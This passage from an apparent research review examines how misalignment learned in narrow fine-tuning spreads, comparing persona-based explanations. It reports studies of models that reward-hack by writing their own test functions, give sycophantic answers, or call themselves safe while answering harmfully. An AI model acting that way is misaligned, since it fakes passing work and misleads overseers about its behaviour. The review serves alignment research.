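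Fine-tuned behaviours transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling someone what to do. In a related experiment, Askin and colleagues trained a Qwen3-14B model to imitate one that was misaligned on medical tutoring. The new model gave misaligned answers to 65% of medical tutoring questions and 75% of requests for medical advice, but only 45% of finance tutoring questions, so changing the subject made more difference than changing the task.

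These are raw rates, so they also depend on how easy it is to misbehave in each test. An open question about a risky investment leaves far more room for harm than a request to summarise a passage on mathematics. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much room each prompt left, and prompts with more room produced more misalignment. Normalised transfer would correct for this.

They also ran a cleaner test in an artificial world, using a small GPT-2 model trained from scratch. Each prompt is a sequence of coded steps. The domain determines which steps can appear and in what order, and the task is a rule for choosing which to give as the answer. Every rule has two versions, such as "the last step" and "the first step". The researchers trained the model to use one version of each rule in every domain, then trained it briefly on the other version for one task in one domain.

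In the simpler of two such worlds, the switch spread to the same task in all five domains, where its rate rose by 84 to 93 percentage points, even though one domain had almost nothing in common with the training domain. The effect on other tasks varied widely. The rate rose by 59 to 78 points for a rule about the most and least frequent steps, but hardly at all for one about which step makes up the majority. Both rules involve counting, as the trained rule did, so it isn't obvious in advance which tasks a model will treat as similar. In the other world, where the researchers set the similarities beforehand, task similarity again mattered more than domain similarity.

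Behaviours also spread further across domains when the model had learned the task well. Askin and colleagues suggest that a model handles a well-learned task with the same computation in every domain, so a change made in one domain affects all of them. This would help explain why sycophancy spreads so easily, but the evidence comes from six artificial tasks.

Repairs depended less on the domain and task. Fine-tuning on good examples from almost any combination of the two removed most of the misalignment, whichever combination had caused it.

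### What the low-transfer experiments held fixed

The swap between risk and insecure code varied few of these conditions. Bozoukov and colleagues ran it on one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with one dataset for each trait, and tested only self-description. They describe no penalty for changes in other domains, so nothing in the training favoured a solution limited to one domain. They didn't compare adapters with full fine-tuning in the swap, or report how the results changed with the layer or the strength of the vectors.

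The fixed rank and layer should have favoured spread. The rank was 1, at which Drake and Eberstadt saw the most misalignment from insecure code, and the code adapter sat at layer 6 of 64, close to the early layers from which unsafe advice spread furthest. The choice of rank or layer is therefore less likely to explain the low transfer. The comparison is loose, though, because the swap used steering vectors, for which depth had no clear effect on spread.

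The two vectors differed in trait, subject and training task. The risk data had the model choose between options, while the code data had it write programs. Askin and colleagues' results suggest that the change of task alone could have reduced transfer. Training one model to choose risky lotteries and another to choose insecure programs from a list would keep the task the same.

Kocielnik and colleagues' card and balloon games were more similar to each other, but the study involved no fine-tuning on risky choices. We therefore can't infer from the 7% retention between games how training on one would affect the other.

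The choice of dataset may matter too. Rao and colleagues found that broad misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. The swap used only one dataset for each trait, so it can't separate the effect of the domain from that of the particular examples.

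## What do domain-localised features imply for persona explanations?

Researchers use persona explanations to account for broad generalisation, such as a model trained on vulnerable code praising dictators. The swap between risk and insecure code produced little of this generalisation, but that isn't clear evidence against persona explanations, because some of them predict low transfer between those two traits and others are vague enough to fit any result.

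### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the most explicit version. On their view, training examples are evidence about which of many possible characters the Assistant is. If an example pairs input x with output y, characters who would answer x with y become more probable, and the rest become less so. Treating the examples as independent, this is Bayes' rule for a character c:

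P(c | data) ∝ P(c) × P(y₁ | x₁, c) × P(y₂ | x₂, c) × …

The formula is an idealisation, because Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning simply conditions the original model on new evidence. But the formula shows how a narrow dataset could have broad effects. A person who slips vulnerabilities into someone else's code is more likely than most to be malicious or subversive, and a malicious or subversive person would also behave badly in conversations unrelated to code.

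In the LessWrong comments on *The Persona Selection Model*, one reader objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. The reader argued that most people who write insecure code mean well and don't know any better. If training on insecure code had left models harmless elsewhere, the theory's supporters could have said that the models had correctly inferred that the code's author was incompetent. One of the theory's proposers replied that the training examples look malicious, because the user makes an ordinary request and the answer adds a vulnerability for no apparent reason. The reader disagreed, saying that programmers take such shortcuts every day.

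The dispute is about how much more often a malicious programmer would write code like this than a careless one, which someone could estimate before any fine-tuning. Suppose 1% of programmers are malicious and add a vulnerability to 90% of their programs, while the other 99% are careless and add one to 30% of theirs. One vulnerable program raises the probability of malice from 1% to only about 3%, as the objection suggests. But each further example multiplies the odds by three, so after ten in a row the probability is 99.8%, and with thousands of examples the base rate hardly matters. If careless programmers added vulnerabilities just as often as malicious ones, the probability would stay at 1% however many examples there were.

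The theory's prediction for a transfer test follows from the same distribution. The probability of some behaviour B after training is

P(B | data) = Σ P(B | c) P(c | data)

where the sum runs over characters. Suppose training on lotteries raises the probability that the Assistant is a gambler from 5% to 95%. If gamblers call their own code insecure 12% of the time and everyone else does so 10% of the time, the rate rises from 10.1% to 11.9%. The Assistant's character has changed almost completely, yet a transfer test would find next to nothing. The theory predicts transfer between two traits only if they tend to occur in the same characters, and it isn't obvious that risky bets and insecure code do.

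Marks and colleagues also say that the Assistant need not be one coherent persona across contexts. In their account, training leaves a distribution over characters, which the conversation narrows further. They also don't claim that personas explain everything. They liken training a model never to produce sexual content to adding a content filter, which changes the output without changing who the Assistant is. A domain-localised feature could be a small addition of this kind.

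### Breadth as a by-product

Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* argues against what it calls the accumulation account, which explains transfer without personas. It holds that training changes whichever directions help with the narrow task, and that some of these also happen to affect other behaviour. Transfer between two tasks would then depend on which computations they share. Low transfer between lotteries and code would be unsurprising, and so would high transfer between traits that no plausible persona combines.

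A single transfer rate therefore can't show which account is right. Nadaf looked for predictions on which they differ, including what happens when a fixed amount of bad data is spread over more subjects. Someone who gives bad advice about four subjects is more likely to be a bad adviser in general than someone who gives bad advice only about finance, who may just be ignorant of it. Spreading the data should therefore strengthen the effect on the persona account. The accumulation account gives no reason to expect the combined effect to exceed the sum of the effects from each subject.

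Nadaf trained one adapter on four domains together, keeping the bad data at about 230,000 tokens, and compared it with the sum of four single-domain adapters, which had no further training. Joint training raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than the sum did. That fits the persona account, but it fell short of the threshold of about 44 nats that Nadaf had set in advance. On a measure that also took account of aligned answers, joint training scored 9.2 nats lower than the sum. In free conversation, 26.9% of answers were misaligned after four-domain training, compared with an average of 15.4% after single-domain training, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

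This is weak support for the persona account. Nadaf's better evidence against accumulation comes from a subspace extracted before any harmful training. Removing it during fine-tuning prevented misalignment, and adding it caused misalignment.

### One feature that gates many behaviours

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) proposes the gateway hypothesis, which makes the stronger claim that a persona vector is a single direction inside the model that controls access to many existing behaviours. Training on insecure code can't plausibly teach a model whom a villain would invite to dinner, so the model must already be able to produce that answer. On this hypothesis, fine-tuning moves the activations along the persona vector, which makes many such answers available together.

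Some of their best evidence comes from representations that change with the active persona. They cite work by Gilg and colleagues on a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the ordinary assistant, this direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. In a model with an evil persona, it is strongly active for phishing. The persona seems to change what the model represents as desirable as well as how it expresses itself, as we would expect if many other computations use the persona feature.

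Beckmann and Butlin also argue that characters occupy a space with few dimensions. Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. Four dimensions captured 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The most important dimension in all three ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon.

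Beckmann and Butlin wouldn't count most points in this space as personas. They reserve the word for stable regions that models tend to enter and do not easily leave, and that affect behaviour coherently across unrelated contexts. They see partial evidence for three: the assistant, the evil persona and a persona that claims to be conscious. A model can also play Charles Darwin, but this seems to be a shallower role that leaves most of the model's representations of truth intact.

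By this definition, a feature that affects only lotteries isn't a persona. The gateway hypothesis doesn't require every narrow fine-tune to move a persona vector, so low transfer would contradict it only if we had independent reason to think that the lottery training had moved one.

The claim that a persona is a single direction is easier to test, but the evidence for it is less favourable. Bad medical advice and insecure code both cause broad misbehaviour, yet the directions Li and colleagues found for them were almost perpendicular. The two fine-tunes therefore don't add the same vector at the layer they measured, though they might still activate a common feature in a later layer. Nadaf's subspace, which has up to four dimensions per layer, also allows more variation between domains than a single direction would.

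Personas can also vary between conversations without any change to the weights. Beckmann and Butlin edited a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming consciousness. They changed only the stored activations from the model's own earlier replies, moving them slightly towards the assistant persona. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a ghost in the machine, while the edited one always called itself a language model. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a model picks up its current persona partly from what it has already said. If so, a persona could be specific to one conversation and still affect every subject discussed in it.

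### Harmful models that describe themselves as safe

If narrow training selects a malicious character, we might expect that character to appear whenever the model talks about itself. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on six harmful datasets. They gave each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. They also measured how often the worst of ten answers to a question was harmful.

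| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Harmful in the worst of ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical and sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The models also differed in which answers they recognised as their own. When choosing between its own answer and an alternative, the insecure-code model picked its own 97% of the time if that answer was safe but only 14% if it was very harmful. The financial model picked its own very harmful answers 99% of the time.

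Self-description can't test the persona theory if the theory fits both harmful models that admit being harmful and those that deny it. A persona theorist could make it fit both by saying that the legal and security models have taken on the character of a liar. Weckauff and colleagues point out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent a persona will be. They suggest that some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without much affecting those behind self-description.

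The split may depend more on how the datasets were made than on their subjects. The financial, medical and sports datasets all come from one earlier project, and the other three come from elsewhere. Different methods of writing the harmful answers might therefore explain why the models describe themselves differently.

Weckauff and colleagues' preliminary analysis of activations is also relevant to the swap experiment. Within each model, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly perpendicular, but classifiers trained on one model's activations worked well on the others, including models fine-tuned in different domains. These results suggest that behaviour and self-assessment are separate from each other but that each is shared across domains. If so, the change of trait alone could explain the separate directions that Bozoukov and colleagues found.

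Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suggest that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. They had models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Across four model families, a measure of how repeatable each character's answers were fell by 75% on average after insecure code and by 60% after secure code, so most of that loss isn't specific to harmful data. Accuracy on a general knowledge test didn't fall detectably, which makes a general loss of ability less likely.

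If Costa and Vicente are right, two domains could produce similar misbehaviour because characters have become cruder in both, without the model switching to one particular villain. They also cite a finding by Li and colleagues that is hard to reconcile with a general switch of this kind. A prompt's distance from the centre of the training data, measured before fine-tuning, predicted harmful answers afterwards. Distance and harmful answers were related differently when a model was prompted to play an evil persona. A behaviour that varies with distance from the training data could look local in one test and shared in another, depending on how far the test questions are from that data.

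### A separate persona for each domain

Bozoukov and colleagues instead suggest that their low transfer rates may reflect models adopting context-specific "self-aware personas" rather than developing one unified sense of awareness. They raise this possibility at the end of their paper and didn't test it separately.

The persona selection model allows the Assistant's character to depend on context, so a character who is reckless only about money is a plausible candidate. People who are reckless in a casino may be careful at work, and a dataset about lotteries contains plenty of evidence about how the Assistant gambles but hardly any about how it programs.

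If each domain can have its own persona, persona explanations can fit any set of transfer results unless we add further constraints. We can say that lotteries and code share a persona if a behaviour carries over between them, and that they have different personas if it doesn't. Saying that the model has a risk-taking persona for lotteries then means only that it takes risks in lotteries, and we could replace "persona" with "feature" without losing any meaning.

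A persona explains more than a feature if it links traits that the training data didn't. To test this, we could ask the original model to play a keen gambler and record what changes besides its willingness to take risks when it talks about lotteries. It might become impatient, overconfident about the odds or scornful of savings accounts. If fine-tuning on choices alone produced the same traits, still only in conversations about lotteries, that would be good evidence for a local gambler persona. If the model only became more willing to take risks, a feature for risk would be enough to explain the change.

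The same approach would make the low transfer rates more informative. Suppose Qwen, when asked to play a gambler, called its code insecure 60% of the time. The persona selection model would then predict a large effect from a vector that made the Assistant a gambler, and the observed rates of about 20% would count against it. If the rate were no higher for a gambler than for other characters, low transfer would be expected. Nobody has reported this measurement for the models in the swap. Prompts also tend to have stronger effects than vectors, so the comparison would need a prompt and a vector that produced similar levels of risk-taking.

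Another commenter on the persona selection model proposed a test with invented characters. Researchers could train a model on documents about two assistants: John, who likes football, Renaissance art and going to the beach, and Sam, who likes basketball, Dutch art and going to the beach. They would then fine-tune the model only to like the beach and see which other tastes appeared. By varying the number of documents about each character, they could measure how prior probability affects the outcome. Because the researchers would have chosen which traits belong together, they couldn't adjust their explanation to fit the results.

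Predictions could also be quantitative. Mukherjee and colleagues measured slopes for how fast a behaviour grows outside its training domain as it grows inside it. Predicting these slopes from associations between traits in the original model would test a persona theory, because the prediction could be wrong. Any theory could be made to fit slopes that had already been measured.

### A default persona and local ones

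*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theory of when a trained behaviour should spread to other contexts and when it should stay where it was trained. In this theory, every language model assistant has a default persona, which is how it behaves without special instructions. The default persona influences the model in all contexts, and particular contexts also bring out local personas. The theory predicts that training in a context close to the default changes the default persona, so the behaviour spreads, while training in a distant context mainly changes the local persona, so the behaviour stays in that context.

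"Context" here means the system prompt, the fixed instruction that comes before the user's message. In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues changed the prompt and kept the subject matter the same. A behaviour confined to one prompt isn't necessarily confined to one domain, so the theory doesn't directly predict whether a behaviour should transfer between lotteries and code.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviours under 15 different prompts, which gave 120 models. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, praising a user's arithmetic and writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem (a form of reward hacking). For each model, they calculated

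narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

For brief reasoning, they compared answer lengths instead of rates. Before fine-tuning, they had also measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from the default, using cosine distance averaged over the middle layers. Greater distance correlated with narrower behaviour, at an average of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. Distance therefore accounts for roughly half of the variation in narrowness in Qwen and a third in Llama.

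It is less clear that the distance measures personas. The prompts include a string of random characters and an instruction to keep reasoning short, neither of which describes a persona. The results might mean only that behaviour spreads between contexts the model represents similarly, and that the default is similar to many of them. If so, transfer to a prompt should depend on its distance from the training prompt, and the default should have no special role.

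To find where the behaviours depend on the context, Zhao and colleagues restored the original model's activations at certain tokens, one layer at a time. Narrow behaviours depended more on the system prompt's tokens, while broad ones depended more on the tokens that introduce the assistant's reply, which are the same under every prompt. In a model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", restoring these shared tokens at layer 16 cut reward hacking from 72% to 46%. The finding about narrow behaviours is not surprising, since any behaviour that depends on the prompt has to get information from it. The role of the shared tokens is more informative, because it suggests a place where a default persona could act.

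### Changing the distance from the default

Zhao and colleagues tested the theory with an intervention, training Qwen in two stages, first under the default prompt and then under another. When both stages taught the model to mention goblins, the narrowness of the second stage fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. Part of this drop is trivial, because the first stage had already made goblins common everywhere. But the second stage also raised the rate under other prompts from 46% to 68%, whereas the same training without a first stage left it at 0.4%. In a cleaner comparison, first teaching the model to mention goblins reduced the narrowness of sycophancy from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

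They also changed the distance directly. Under a prompt describing a playful, nerdy mentor, they trained Qwen to reproduce its own default responses to 8,000 passages of web text. The prompt's distance from the default fell from 0.0221 to 0.0014. The researchers then taught Qwen three behaviours under the mentor prompt, and the table shows how narrow each one was.

| Training before the behaviour | Distance from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
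|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor prompt made to match the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | -0.1 |
| Two unrelated prompts made to match | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Matching the default made all three behaviours spread more, as the theory predicts. In the last row, which serves as a control, the distance hardly changed, but sycophancy still became nine points less narrow and reward hacking more than seven points narrower. Changes of that size may come from extra training of any kind. Matching the default had larger effects than that on sycophancy and reward hacking, but its effect on goblins was only slightly larger.

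### Keeping the default persona fixed

If changes to the default persona cause behaviour to spread, keeping it fixed should stop the spread. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's responses under the default prompt:

loss = task loss + KL(original model ‖ fine-tuned model), both under the default prompt

This resembles the penalty that confined bad medical advice to medicine, but it limits the behaviour's spread across prompts rather than subjects. With it, Qwen trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins 61% of the time under that prompt and 4.5% of the time under others. Without it, the rates were 56% and 39.4%.

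They then used a version of the penalty in reinforcement learning on programming problems. The grader had a flaw that let the model get full marks by defining its own test function. Ordinary training produced reward hacking in 42% to 55% of answers, depending on the prompt, and the penalty reduced this to at most 0.2%. Accuracy under the training prompt was 38.0% before training, 45.4% after ordinary training and 44.2% with the penalty. A standard KL penalty also eliminated the hacking, but accuracy reached only 40.7%.

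This result is useful but isn't clear evidence for the hierarchy. The penalty applied only under the default prompt, so a local persona could have learned to cheat under the training prompt, but it didn't. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to try the exploit, so that reinforcement learning had nothing to reward.

One of their smaller experiments does change the subject between training and testing. They fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice with a fixed trigger in the system prompt, then asked it general questions outside finance. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

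| Trigger | Ordinary training, trigger present | Ordinary training, other prompts | With penalty, trigger present | With penalty, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 61.3% | 4.6% |
| Date | 60.8% | 40.3% | 59.5% | 2.1% |
| Unusual character | 67.0% | 27.7% | 61.1% | 2.4% |
| Number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 68.8% | 3.3% |

With the penalty, the misalignment appeared almost only when the trigger was present, but it still extended well beyond finance. A model can therefore have a persona that is specific to one context but general across subjects. This is a better example of a context-specific persona than anything in the swap experiment, because the same change affects many kinds of question and the researchers chose in advance where it would apply.

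### Which persona claims does low transfer contradict?

The swap results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every narrow fine-tune works by moving one general feature for character. They also count against the more specific proposal that Qwen2.5-Coder has a reckless persona covering both gambling and careless programming. If lottery training had strongly activated such a persona, the model should have described its code as insecure much more often than it did.

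Domain-localised features are consistent with the persona selection model, which predicts transfer only between traits that tend to occur together. This is weak support, because nobody specified in advance how closely gambling and insecure code should go together. The gateway hypothesis also remains plausible for harmful advice, since Vetter and colleagues found in four open models that single features can produce misbehaviour in many domains. However, the hypothesis can't be extended to every direction learned by fine-tuning.

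Low transfer between tasks that involve the same trait would be more damaging to persona explanations. Kocielnik and colleagues' card and balloon games come closest to showing this, because a risk-taking character should presumably play both boldly, and only about 7% of the effect carried over. But the study involved no fine-tuning on risky choices, and the vectors may have represented favourable odds. If training on one game made a model describe itself as a risk-taker but did not change how it played the other, it would be hard to say what the risk-taking persona explained.
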